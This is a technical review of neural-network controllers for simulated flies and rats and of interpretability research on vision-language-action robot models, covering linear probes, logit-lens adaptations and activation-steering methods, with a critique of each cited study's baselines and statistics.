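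Newer controllers take their wiring directly from the fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns the connectome of an adult fly into a network and trains it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The network learned from fewer samples than the other networks tested. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses a fly-inspired network to control a humanoid, entirely in simulation.

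Fast learning is evidence that the wiring is useful for control, but it doesn't show that units in the trained network behave like the neurons they represent, because reinforcement learning can give a connection whatever strength helps the body move. A useful baseline would be a shuffled connectome in which each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners. If the shuffled version learned equally fast and predicted recordings equally well, the fly's particular circuits would not be responsible for either result.

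Work on the rat has mostly aimed to make the virtual animal do more. Aldarondo and colleagues' controller could only imitate. Zhang and colleagues reused their trained decoder in new tasks by having another network supply the motor intention. The resulting rat walked with a footfall pattern much like a real rat's, but it couldn't exceed about 0.6 metres per second. A network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but its gait was jittery and unnatural.

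*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* adds a second network that produces spontaneous movement by learning which latents tend to occur in each posture. When the researchers sampled from this network with little added noise, the virtual rat's movements were about as diverse as those of the recorded animals. Without it, the virtual rat tended to stay in one kind of behaviour. The network should make it possible to simulate tasks in which a rat has to explore before it finds a reward. Both these tests and Zhang and colleagues' tests of tracking accuracy compare the virtual rat's movements with those of real rats, and neither set involves neural activity.

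### What else could produce a good fit

Network activity can predict a neuron's firing better than movement measurements do even if the brain and the network share no mechanism. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is proportional to how fast the head turns, in either direction. A linear model that receives the velocity $v$, positive to the right and negative to the left, cannot predict the firing rate if the rat turns both ways equally often. If the model instead receives two network units, $\max(0, v)$ and $\max(0, -v)$, it can predict the rate perfectly, because their sum is $|v|$. Any layer of simple nonlinear units would probably contain something like these two, even with random weights. The network may therefore predict better because it provides many nonlinear combinations of the movement data, not because it has learned to control a body.

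Having many units makes the problem worse. With 200 independent time points and 100 predictors unrelated to the neuron, a regression still explains about half of the neuron's variance in the data used for fitting. Testing on held-out data corrects this if the held-out stretches are far enough in time from the fitting data, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Held-out testing doesn't solve the problem of the head-turning neuron, because that fit would hold up on new data.

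As with the walking controllers, the natural control is an untrained network of the same design, given the same inputs. Movement features with added nonlinear terms and some history would be a fair second control. Representational similarity analysis is less flexible than regression because it fits no weights for individual neurons. But the brain and the network are performing the same behaviours, so both will tend to represent two bouts of walking similarly, and walking and grooming differently, even if their computations differ.

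Evidence suggests that not every network matches recorded brain activity. Almani and colleagues describe recurrent networks that reproduced monkeys' muscle activity, and whose units closely matched motor cortex when training also pushed them towards simple solutions. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes a model that predicted neural activity in conditions it had not encountered, which is a harder test than predicting another stretch of the same behaviour. However, that model was constrained with neural data during training, so its success is weaker evidence that learning to move is enough to produce brain-like activity.

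Several architectures may still fit the recordings equally well. In Merel and colleagues' virtual rodent, the core and policy differed in largely the same ways whether the policy had one, two or three layers. If such variants predict neurons about equally well, the recordings can't identify the brain's architecture. They support what the variants share, which may be just the body and the task.

The simulated bodies also weaken the comparison. The virtual rat has motors at its joints where a real one has muscles, and many patterns of muscle activity produce the same torque. Two opposing muscles pulling on a joint with 12 and 10 newtons produce the same net pull as two pulling with 3 and 1, but they make the joint much stiffer. A neuron that controls stiffness would have no counterpart in a network that outputs only torques. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers do not necessarily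 reproduce the animal's own motor commands, and they suggest adding recordings of muscle activity and ground forces to the training. In their rat model, only the paws and head make contact with the ground and body parts can't touch each other, so the model is poorly suited to studying grooming.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that simulations easily produce plausible results and false confidence, but they argue that the necessary detail depends on the question. For example, a study of the spinal circuits that drive tendons needs realistic tendons, while a study of how an animal chooses its next action may not.

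### Adding weight to the head

Adding a small weight to a rat's head could help show whether a neuron encodes posture or the torque that an inverse model computes, even if both explanations fit undisturbed behaviour equally well. Holding a 50-gram head level, with its centre of mass 3 centimetres from the joint, requires a torque of 0.0147 newton metres. Adding 5 grams at the centre of mass raises the torque by 10% without changing the posture. A neuron that encodes posture should keep firing at the same rate, while one that encodes torque might go from 20 to 22 spikes per second. If spiking is purely random, about three minutes of matched posture in each condition would make that difference four times its standard error.

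Zhang and colleagues have already varied the mass of the virtual rat's head, and its tracking error stayed close to normal. Researchers can therefore use the network to predict each neuron's activity before attaching a load to a real rat. The encoding weights have to stay at their unloaded values, because refitting them would let either model account for the change. The test should also include the untrained network, because its activity will change with the load too if its inputs include joint torque readings. In that case, only the trained network's additional accuracy would count as evidence for a learned inverse model.

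Rats feel the extra weight, so a neuron might respond to the sensation without helping to command the movement. Activity that changes before the head moves, once the rat is used to the weight, is harder to explain as a response to that sensation. Even then, the experiment wouldn't show that the movement depends on the neuron.

Testing whether neurons play the same role as the parts of the network they resemble requires silencing them. Merel and colleagues' interventions suggest that disrupting neurons that resemble the policy should spoil the movement itself, while disrupting those that resemble the core should misdirect it. This is difficult because, as Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out, current techniques affect either a few neurons or whole regions and cell types, and a test of network-level theories would require perturbing many cells in a chosen pattern.

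Silencing a whole region can still be informative. A 2015 study by Kawai and colleagues, which Merel and colleagues cite as a source for their tasks, found that motor cortex is necessary for learning a motor skill but not for performing it. For such a skill, a network's units could predict the activity of most motor cortex neurons yet play a different role. Silencing would reveal this difference if the virtual rat could no longer perform the skill without the matching units, while a real rat could still perform it without motor cortex.

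## What can be read out of vision-language-action models

A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so researchers can label each moment of a rollout and test whether a probe recovers the labels from a VLA's activations. Most such studies start with simple facts, such as whether a bowl is on a plate or how high the gripper is.

### The scene now and a moment later

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenVLA checkpoint fine-tuned on ten LIBERO tasks. In each task, the robot must pick up a particular black bowl and put it on a plate. They listed 224 facts about objects ("bowl 1 is on the plate") and 12 about the action ("the gripper holds bowl 1", "the arm should move towards the plate"). At each of 33 layers, they trained one linear probe to predict the object facts and another to predict the action facts, using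 data from 50 successful rollouts. They split the data by rollout, so near-identical frames could not appear in both the training and test sets.

Probe accuracy was above 90% in most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected early layers to be best for object facts and later layers for action facts, but found no such pattern. They suspect the tasks were too uniform. Every object except the two black bowls always starts in the same place, and the destination is always the plate. The accuracies are hard to judge because Lu and colleagues report no baseline for always guessing the more common answer. If a fact is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" scores 95%, and they removed only facts that were true in under 1% or over 99% of training frames. The action facts are also weak evidence of a plan, since "the arm should move towards the plate" becomes true once the gripper holds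 the bowl, which is visible in the image.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for something that a single image doesn't show, namely how the scene is about to change. They averaged the vectors that represent the image at the network's input into one embedding $e_t$ per time step. Probes then predicted the change in this embedding over the next $K$ steps from an activation $x_t$:

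$$e_{t+K} - e_t \approx W^\top x_t$$

The later embedding closely resembles the current one, so predicting it directly would have been too easy. On 400 LIBERO episodes, the best probes reached a test $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks, although 400 episodes may have been too few to train the networks properly.

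Probes given the activations beat the baseline, the same kind of probe trained on the embeddings alone, in all 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, however, the winning probe also received the embedding, so it had more input than the baseline. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA gives better evidence, because its activations beat the embeddings only some of the time. Training therefore seems to make the coming change easier to read from the activations.

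Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model. But a world model should predict the results of different actions, and these recordings contain only one action for each state. For example, when the robot on a line has a gain of 0.2 and no push, its position changes by $-0.89x$ over ten steps. A probe that finds only the current position $x$ can therefore predict the robot's future position perfectly, but it would fail as soon as the robot acted differently.

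### Arm positions and commands in four models

Buurmeijer and colleagues applied the same method to π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and to OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another collection of real-robot demonstrations. For each layer, they averaged the backbone's vectors over all image patches, words and other inputs, then fitted linear probes to predict the arm's state and the recorded command. The scores below are for the best layer on held-out data.

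| Quantity | Result across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Gripper position (three axes) | $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Gripper orientation (three angles) | $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Movement and rotation commands | $R^2$ well below that of the matching state |
| Gripper open or closed | Accuracy close to 100% |
| Command to open or close | Accuracy varies more between models |

π0.5 had the highest average $R^2$ for the continuous quantities, though not the highest accuracy for the gripper. The type of data made more difference than the type of model. From LIBERO to DROID, scores for the state hardly changed, while those for commands fell by about a third.

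Buurmeijer and colleagues offer two explanations. Policies trained on LIBERO may have learned a fairly rigid rule from state to action, whereas DROID's operators did the same task in different ways, which could lead to a more spread-out representation of several possible actions. Real commands are also noisier. If a third of the variance in a command comes from an operator's unpredictable hand movements, even a perfect probe can't exceed an $R^2$ of 0.67.

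Having several possible actions can lower the score just as much. Suppose half the operators pass an obstacle on the left, with a command of −1, and half on the right, with +1. The best single prediction from the image is 0, which gives an $R^2$ of 0 even if the network represents both routes accurately. In π0 and π0.5, the choice between such routes may depend on random noise that the action expert receives and the backbone does not. The score for commands can therefore be low even when the backbone contains all the information the expert needs.

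Averaging over positions may also make Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes miss information, such as a detail present at only one of several hundred positions. They assume that averaging preserves most of what matters, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites Grant and colleagues' finding that it destroys information critical for actions.

### What the model had to work out from images

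Probes for gripper position scored at least 0.81 on OpenVLA, which receives no proprioceptive input, so the model must have inferred the position from its single image. The other models' scores may partly reflect the joint readings they received. A researcher could test this by giving those models false readings with an unchanged image and checking whether the probe's output follows the readings or the image.

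MolmoBot, a newer open VLA, allows a cleaner test because its proprioceptive readings go only to the action expert, not to the backbone. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers teleported the simulated arm and the target object to many positions and tested probes of the backbone in houses not used to fit them. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 for the gripper's position and 0.75 for the target's, with errors smaller than the gripper's width. Teleporting breaks the link between the arm's position and the stage of the task, which a probe could otherwise use.

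The backbone encodes the distance from gripper to target along two separate sets of directions. One gives the distance with an error of about 1.3 cm when the gripper is within 15 cm of the target, and the other with an error of about 3.6 cm from 15 to 70 cm. Erasing 32 of the long-range directions reduced the long-range $R^2$ from 0.84 to nearly zero but left the short-range $R^2$ at 0.71. A single probe for distance would have scored worse and would not have revealed this division.

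The study also froze the arm mid-task. A probe on the action expert classified the stage of the task, such as reaching, grasping or placing. When the arm stopped during a reach, the probe's output shifted towards grasping, and the policy issued more commands to close the gripper. The expert seems to infer the stage partly from movement, so an otherwise accurate stage probe can be wrong whenever the robot pauses.

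In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three claims that are easily confused when a probe scores well. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on ordinary data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the researcher changes an input that the quantity depends on. It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction changes the policy's actions the way a real change in the quantity would.

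A probe on an early layer of π0.5 predicted the fraction of the task remaining with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Swapping the object named in the instruction, so that a robot carrying a pear was told to move an apple, barely changed the probe's output. This is not very surprising, because word and image vectors have hardly mixed so early in the network, and the probe reads an average over all positions, which changing one word barely affects.

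A probe at layer 10, trained with swapped instructions labelled "no progress", did respond to the swap, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33. It may have learned to detect a mismatch between instruction and scene rather than progress on the new task. Bhardwaj and colleagues also added 20% progress along the early probe's direction. Probes at later layers registered no change, and the policy did not produce the actions from further along in the demonstration. (Whether the robot uses the instruction at all is a separate question, and it needs rollouts.)

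### Why language-model tools transfer poorly

Linear probes need only activations and labels, so they work on almost any network. Other tools depend on how language models are built. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven properties that researchers can assume in language models, including a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix and one forward pass per output. A VLA lacks between two and six of them, depending on its design. These tools still return plausible numbers on a VLA, but the numbers don't mean what they would in a language model.

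The logit lens is a good example. In a language model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer $\ell$, as in this formula from *Interpretability without actionability* (2026):

$$\text{logits}_\ell = h_\ell\, W_U^\top$$

The highest-scoring token indicates what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. Researchers usually apply the model's final normalization before scoring the tokens, as *MicroLens* (2026) describes. The lens also works on OpenVLA because its actions are tokens in the vocabulary. OpenVLA-OFT instead has an action head, a small neural network that turns the last layer's vectors into continuous commands. The lens would still rank tokens at the action positions, but the robot's movement would not depend on that ranking.

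A model with an action expert has a second residual stream. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), the expert has 36 blocks, one for each layer of the backbone, and each block receives information from the backbone at the same depth. The expert's vectors have 768 numbers, and its output is a movement rather than a word. Researchers can still apply the lens to the backbone. However, a sensible word at the backbone's last layer is not evidence that the movement depends on that word, because the expert also uses information from all the earlier layers.

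The expert's own output matrix can be applied to its earlier layers instead, but in a flow-matching model that matrix produces the direction from noise to action, $v = A - \varepsilon$, and not the action. For example, if the policy assigns all probability to a 2 cm command, the output is 0.5 when the noise is 1.5 and 3 when the noise is −1. The two readings differ greatly even though the intended movement is identical.

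The expert also runs several times for each chunk. According to *MambaAct* (2026), ten steps is a common choice, while the backbone runs only once. The input to the expert is different at every step, so "the reading at layer 5" is really ten readings. In this case a small correction helps. Adding back the current mixture of noise and action gives

$$\hat A = A^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v,$$

which is 2 cm for either noise sample and at every step, provided that $v$ is accurate. The corrected lens still assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one. For language models, the tuned lens drops this assumption by learning a translation for each layer, and an action expert would probably need one too.

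Activation patching, the single-pass relative of activation injection, needs a different adjustment when actions are continuous. In language models, researchers usually measure its effect on the probability of a correct token. For continuous actions, they have to choose a measure of distance between movements instead. Two action chunks can be numerically close but have very different results if only one of them closes the gripper around a mug.

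### Probes that take the action into account

The linear representation hypothesis, developed for language models, holds that concepts such as gender or language correspond to fixed directions in activation space. Researchers use these directions for probing and steering. Jeong and colleagues argue that fixed directions are not enough for a robot, because the quantities that matter for control are often future ones, which depend on what the robot does.

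Let $\lambda(x)$ be the model's representation in state $x$, and let $\psi$ be a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. If the robot carries out the action sequence $u$, it reaches the state $F_u(x)$. The quantity allows linear probing if some function $\gamma_\psi$ of the action sequence satisfies

$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \langle \lambda(x),\ \gamma_\psi(u) \rangle$$

for every state and every allowed action sequence. The probe is still linear in the representation, but each candidate action has its own direction. The usual fixed probe is the special case in which nothing moves.

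The quantity allows linear steering in state $x$ if there is a direction $\lambda_\psi(x)$ such that

$$\alpha \mapsto \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \lambda(x) + \alpha \lambda_\psi(x))}\big[\psi(F_u(x))\big]$$

never decreases. In words, pushing the representation further along the direction must never lower the expected result. This direction may differ from state to state.

Jeong and colleagues use the path signature, a list of numbers that summarizes a sequence of commands, to build $\gamma_\psi$. The simplest entries are the totals of each command over time. The next entries multiply pairs of commands and depend on which came first, and later entries do the same for longer combinations.

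A small cart shows why the order matters. The cart drives forward at speed $v$, turns at rate $\omega$, and has a small heading angle $\theta$. Its sideways position $p$ changes at the rate $\theta v$. After a time $H$, it is

$$p(H) = p + \theta \int_0^H v\,dt + \iint_{t_1 < t_2} \omega(t_1)\,v(t_2)\,dt_1\,dt_2$$

Suppose a cart starts at $p = \theta = 0$. If it turns at 1 radian per second for half a second and then drives at 1 metre per second for half a second, it ends up 0.25 metres to the side. If it drives first and then turns, it ends up at 0. The totals are the same both times, and only the last term differs.

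The formula is also an exact linear probe, with the three numbers $(p, \theta, 1)$ coming from the state and their coefficients from the action. The formula shows why steering has to depend on the state as well. Driving 0.1 metres further moves the cart 2 cm to the left if $\theta = 0.2$ and 2 cm to the right if $\theta = -0.2$, so a fixed edit that makes the cart drive further would help in one state and harm in the other.

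Jeong and colleagues prove that a suitable representation exists for any finite set of quantities and any desired accuracy. The proof constructs it from derivatives of the robot's equations of motion, and requires bounded commands, a short enough time horizon and motion that depends very smoothly on the state. The smoothness condition is a poor fit for contact, such as a gripper hitting a mug. The representation may also have to be large. With seven commands plus time, there are 4,681 combinations of up to four terms, and the construction needs a set of 4,681 for each quantity. One of OpenVLA's vectors has only 4,096 numbers.

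The theorem shows that linear probes for future quantities are possible in principle. As Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish whether training produces a representation that makes such probes work. A trained model also has only its camera images and other inputs, whereas the constructed representation depends on the full physical state, including anything the cameras can't see.

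### Predicting what an action will do

The evidence about a trained model comes from OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, Jeong and colleagues restored the simulator to the same state 32 times, once to run the policy's own chunk of eight actions and 31 times to run different variations on it. They probed the last layer's vectors, just before the action head, for the change in each mug's position over the chunk. The table gives the $R^2$ on held-out episodes.

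| Mug and axis | Action left out | Action has the same effect in every state | Effect depends linearly on the representation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, x | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White, y | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| White, height | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Yellow and white, x | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Yellow and white, y | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yellow and white, height | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

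Including the action improves the probe's predictions of every quantity, and letting the action's effect vary with the state improves them further. A neural network adds little, so the linear form is nearly sufficient. However, the probe already does well without the action, since the policy's own action chunk follows from the representation and the other 31 chunks are only variations on it.

This affects one of the paper's main comparisons. A fixed probe for the white mug's current height predicts its height after the chunk with an $R^2$ of 0.64, while the action-dependent probe reaches 0.95. A probe that predicts the change in height without the action reaches 0.92, so most of the gap has little to do with comparing actions.

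Jeong and colleagues say the representation encodes what an action will do to the objects, but OpenVLA-OFT's activations might describe only the current scene, with the probe learning the physics from the simulator's 32 outcomes per state. In the cart example, the representation similarly contains only the current position and heading, and the knowledge of how actions change them is in the probe. Fitting the same probe to the true positions of the mugs and gripper would show whether the activations contain anything beyond the current scene.

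### Directions that read well but steer badly

To turn the probe into a steering direction, Jeong and colleagues calculated how small changes in the representation alter the action head's output. They combined this with the probe's estimate of how each change in the action affects the mug or gripper. The resulting direction moved the quantity steadily the right way in 138 of 140 tests (seven quantities, 20 states each). Its effect was nearly the same as that of the best direction they could find by trying small changes in the simulator.

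Part of this success is due to the choice of layer, since only the small action head comes after it. The test provides little evidence about whether an edit in the middle of the network would work. The steering theorem doesn't cover this model, because it assumes a stochastic policy of a particular mathematical form, while OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same action chunk from the same representation.

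Simpler directions were less effective than the best direction. The action-dependent probe's own direction, without the calculation for the action head, achieved between 4% and 74% of the best direction's effect. The direction of an ordinary fixed probe often had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering with it towards a greater gripper height lowered the gripper by 4.2 mm over the tested range, while the best direction raised it by 9.5 mm. Steering the white mug towards its plate with the fixed probe's direction moved the mug 11.3 mm further away.

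Jeong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the policy may be compensating for a perceived state. The robot on a line would do this, moving 0.2 cm to the left if an edit made its position appear 1 cm too far to the right. Another possibility is that the fixed probe picks up a correlation in the recordings. If the arm usually descends from high positions, the direction that best predicts "high" may overlap with the one that produces "go down". In either case, the probe would measure height correctly but still be the wrong direction for raising the arm.

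## Steering vision-language-action models through their activations

Jeong and colleagues recomputed their steering direction for every state. Other groups have steered VLAs with simpler edits, some of which worked on real robot arms.

### Clamping neurons by the words they promote

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward part with thousands of neurons. For an input $x$, neuron $i$ computes a number $f_i(x)$, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream:

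$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vector $w_i$, called a value vector, is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with activations, gives a list of the words that the neuron promotes. In the π0 model that Häon and colleagues examined, one neuron's list began with "tough" and "strength", and another's consisted of first names such as Javier and Jorge. Action tokens belong to the same vocabulary, so they can appear on these lists too.

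To find out how much of this survives robot training, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. Neurons with a shared pattern in at least 4 of their top 30 words were about equally common in both models, so such patterns remained after training even though π0 outputs only actions. Action tokens appeared at every layer and were most common in the last. Further training on DROID mainly changed which action tokens the neurons promoted.

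A word list describes what a neuron would contribute if no other layer came after it, so a neuron that promotes "slow" need not slow the arm. To test this, Häon and colleagues chose a group of neurons $S$ and clamped their activations to a fixed value $\alpha$, which changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 10 adds 9.5 times the value vector of a neuron whose activation was 0.5, and subtracts 2 times the value vector of a neuron whose activation was 12. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 switches the neurons off rather than leaving their activations unchanged.

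The simulation experiments clamped 10 or 20 of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 neurons at values from 2 to 20 during LIBERO's long tasks. The gripper's displacement was on average 27.73% larger with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. This figure doesn't compare either condition with the unsteered robot, so it would be about the same if the slow neurons reduced displacement by 22% and the fast ones had no effect.

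The effect also varied widely, from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations over ten comparisons, and Häon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all ten. If these are standard deviations of the paired differences, an effect of 0.09 needs about 1,300 pairs to reach p < 0.001. Each setting had only 100 rollouts, so the test probably treated individual time steps as independent samples, which they aren't.

The neurons' depth in the network mattered more. When the team clamped neurons for "up", the gripper's mean displacement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with neurons from the later half and 0.007 with neurons from the earlier half. Late neurons are close to the output, and some promote actions directly. The token for an action value of 0.428 ranked second on the list for one neuron in the "up" group, so clamping that neuron could move the arm even if the word "up" played no part.

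The robot experiments used π0-FAST on the UR5 arm. The fine-tuning recordings contained equal numbers of low, medium and high movements for one task, and equal numbers of slow, medium and fast movements for the other. The instructions did not specify the height or speed. Häon and colleagues clamped six neurons at 10 and ran ten rollouts per condition. The "low" neurons produced the lowest trajectories and the "slow" neurons the smallest displacements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons produced movements similar to the unsteered baseline. The project page nevertheless presents videos of all four as successful steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the baseline may already have been high and fast. That is possible, though only a third of the recordings for the first task showed high movements.

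The word lists suggest another explanation. One neuron in the "low" group promoted "low" and "high" alternately, and one in the "high" group also promoted "low". Such neurons may signal that height is relevant without specifying a direction. Half of the neurons in the "slow" group were for "safe", so the smaller movements may not have come from the concept of slowness. Six random neurons had little effect, but the team used the same six throughout, so this control covers only one random selection.

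The speed test has a more basic limitation, which is that it was open-loop. At every step the researchers computed the actions for all conditions, but the robot executed only the unsteered ones. The test shows that steering the "slow" neurons shrinks the next command on images from an unsteered rollout, but a robot that acted on the smaller commands might finish later, stall, or make up the lost distance with larger commands. The height test did execute the steered actions, so its result for "low" is stronger evidence.

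In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another real arm with a fine-tuned π0.5. They clamped six neurons for words such as "red" and "crimson", or six for "yellow" and "golden", while instructing the arm only to approach the chips. Over ten rollouts per condition, the arm's preference for one colour overlapped with its preference when they clamped random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

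A colour that identifies a target may be harder to steer than a speed. The design of π0.5 may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues explain that its action expert never receives the output of the backbone's last layer, and that an edit to any late layer reaches few of the expert's layers. In OpenVLA, clamping worked best in the late layers.

### The smallest push that changes a readout

Buurmeijer and colleagues chose their direction from behaviour instead of words. They fitted a linear probe that predicts a quantity $\xi$ from an activation $x$, and specified an interval in which the prediction should lie. While the policy runs, a controller finds the shortest push $u$ that brings the prediction into that interval:

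$$\min_u \lVert u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_{\min} \le W^\top (x+u) + b \le \xi_{\max}$$

Any push can be split into a part along $W$ and a part $v$ at right angles to it, so that $u = cW + v$. The second part doesn't affect the prediction, because $W^\top v = 0$, but it makes the push longer:

$$\lVert u \rVert^2 = c^2 \lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The shortest push therefore has $v = 0$. It changes the prediction by $c\lVert W \rVert^2$, and it needs to go only as far as the nearer end of the interval. With $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$, this gives

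$$u = \begin{cases} (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,W / \lVert W \rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat\xi > \xi_{\max} \\ (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,W / \lVert W \rVert^2 & \text{if } \hat\xi < \xi_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a probe for lift in centimetres has $W = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, and the limit is 10 cm. The activation $x = (3,\ 1.5)$ gives a prediction of 15 cm, which is 5 cm too high. Since $\lVert W \rVert^2 = 25$, the push is $-5 \cdot (3, 4)/25 = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$, which has length 1. The new activation, $(2.4,\ 0.7)$, gives exactly 10 cm. Changing only the first number would also work, but the push would need a length of 1.67. An activation with a prediction of 8 cm gets no push. Adding the same push every time would needlessly lower that prediction to 3 cm, and would only lower a prediction of 20 cm to 15 cm, which is still over the limit.

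The probe reads an average over all images, words and other inputs, so the controller adds $u$ at every position. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest total change, measured as a sum of squares, that shifts the average by $u$. With two positions, adding 1 to each shifts the average by 1 and gives a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, whereas adding 2 to one of them gives $2^2 = 4$. However, a change that is small by this measure can still disrupt the policy if later layers are sensitive to it.

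The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction will be in the interval. To see whether the actions follow, Buurmeijer and colleagues first added different multiples of $W$ to single layers of π0 and π0-FAST. As the multiple grew, the average vertical command changed steadily, and the other movement and rotation commands behaved similarly. The gripper command was less regular. They then ran π0.5 in closed loop and counted how often the robot made the preferred choice:

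| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Prompting | Clamped neurons | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulation, 100 rollouts) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle (robot, 50) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (robot, 50) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (robot, 50) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

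The robot grasped the mug in every condition, so steering affected where it held the mug, not whether it could pick it up. The last two tasks tested only whether the robot handled the chosen object, not whether it could finish loading the blender or oven. The controller added about 1% to computing time.

These probes differ from the height probe that steered badly in Jeong and colleagues' test. The height probe measured where the gripper was, so the policy may have compensated for the push. The mug probe predicted which grasp the robot would eventually use, so there is no obvious reason for the policy to counteract a push towards "handle". The mug probe also needed few examples of the preferred behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted it on the 50 unsteered rollouts, only seven of which ended in a handle grasp.

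With 50 rollouts per condition, the mug result is 28 percentage points above prompting, a difference of three standard errors and well beyond chance. For the bowls, the controller's 50 out of 50 is hard to distinguish from the 47 out of 50 with clamped neurons.

The experiments don't compare steering with pushing the activations the same distance in random directions. This comparison matters most for the blender and the oven, because the unsteered robot chose each about half the time. Almost any consistent push might make it favour one object, and a random push would favour the right one half the time. Reversing the push would be another useful test, since the direction would clearly control the choice if the robot then always picked up the fork. The objects would also have to swap places between rollouts, because a probe could otherwise learn "left" instead of "banana".

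### Adjusting the strength with feedback

Clamped neurons keep the same value whether the arm is crossing open space or inserting a mug into a microwave. Babu and colleagues therefore developed CTRL-STEER, which measures the arm's height or speed $c_t$ and changes the clamping value at every step. Their first version uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard method in engineering. It computes the value from the distance to a target $c^*$:

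$$e_t = c^* - c_t, \qquad \alpha_t = 4\,e_t + 0.5\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_t) + (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to errors that are changing quickly. The controller keeps $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 20. If an arm stays one metre below its target, the first term stays at 4 and the second grows by 0.5 at each step, so their sum is about 14 after 20 steps.

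The target was twice the arm's starting height or a speed of 30 cm/s, and the unsteered arm never reached either. The error therefore tends to stay positive and accumulate, so the controller keeps pushing the arm towards greater height or speed and has little chance to settle.

The choice of neurons is harder to understand. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons that promote "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward", removed ambiguous ones by hand, and kept ten. The PID controller sets all ten to the same value. If they include neurons for both "up" and "down", raising that value promotes both directions, and there is no reason to expect a steady upward push.

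The second version can separate them because a small network trained by reinforcement learning gives each neuron its own value. The network receives the ten activations, their latest changes, its previous output and the fraction of the episode completed. Its reward combines height or speed with task success. Babu and colleagues train a new network for each task. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites.

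| OpenVLA | Success, height steering | Mean height | Success, speed steering | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.37% | 79.2 cm | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Neurons fixed at 20 | 27.37% | 75.6 cm | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 78.7 cm | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

Both controllers avoid the collapse in success that comes with strong fixed steering, but they barely change the arm's behaviour. Its mean height and speed are nearly the same as without steering, and so are the averages of the other measures, including the height that the arm exceeds 5% of the time. With so little change in behaviour, a near-normal success rate is unsurprising. Strong fixed steering doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour either, since it made the arm slower in two of the four suites.

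Babu and colleagues explain some of the small effects as a deliberate compromise, in which the controller steers less when a high arm would endanger the task. Their microwave example fits this explanation. Such a controller could still raise the arm whenever that is safe, but there is little sign of this in the averages.

The learned controller's success rate was higher than the unsteered policy's by 4.75 points under speed steering and 2.5 points under height steering. With 800 rollouts per condition, the first gain is about twice its standard error and the second is about equal to its standard error. Unlike the unsteered policy, the controller was trained on each task with a reward for success. A better comparison would be with the same controller trained for success alone, which would show whether steering for speed contributed anything. The training also depended on initial values from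 the PID controller. Without them, average success under speed steering was 71%, no better than without steering.

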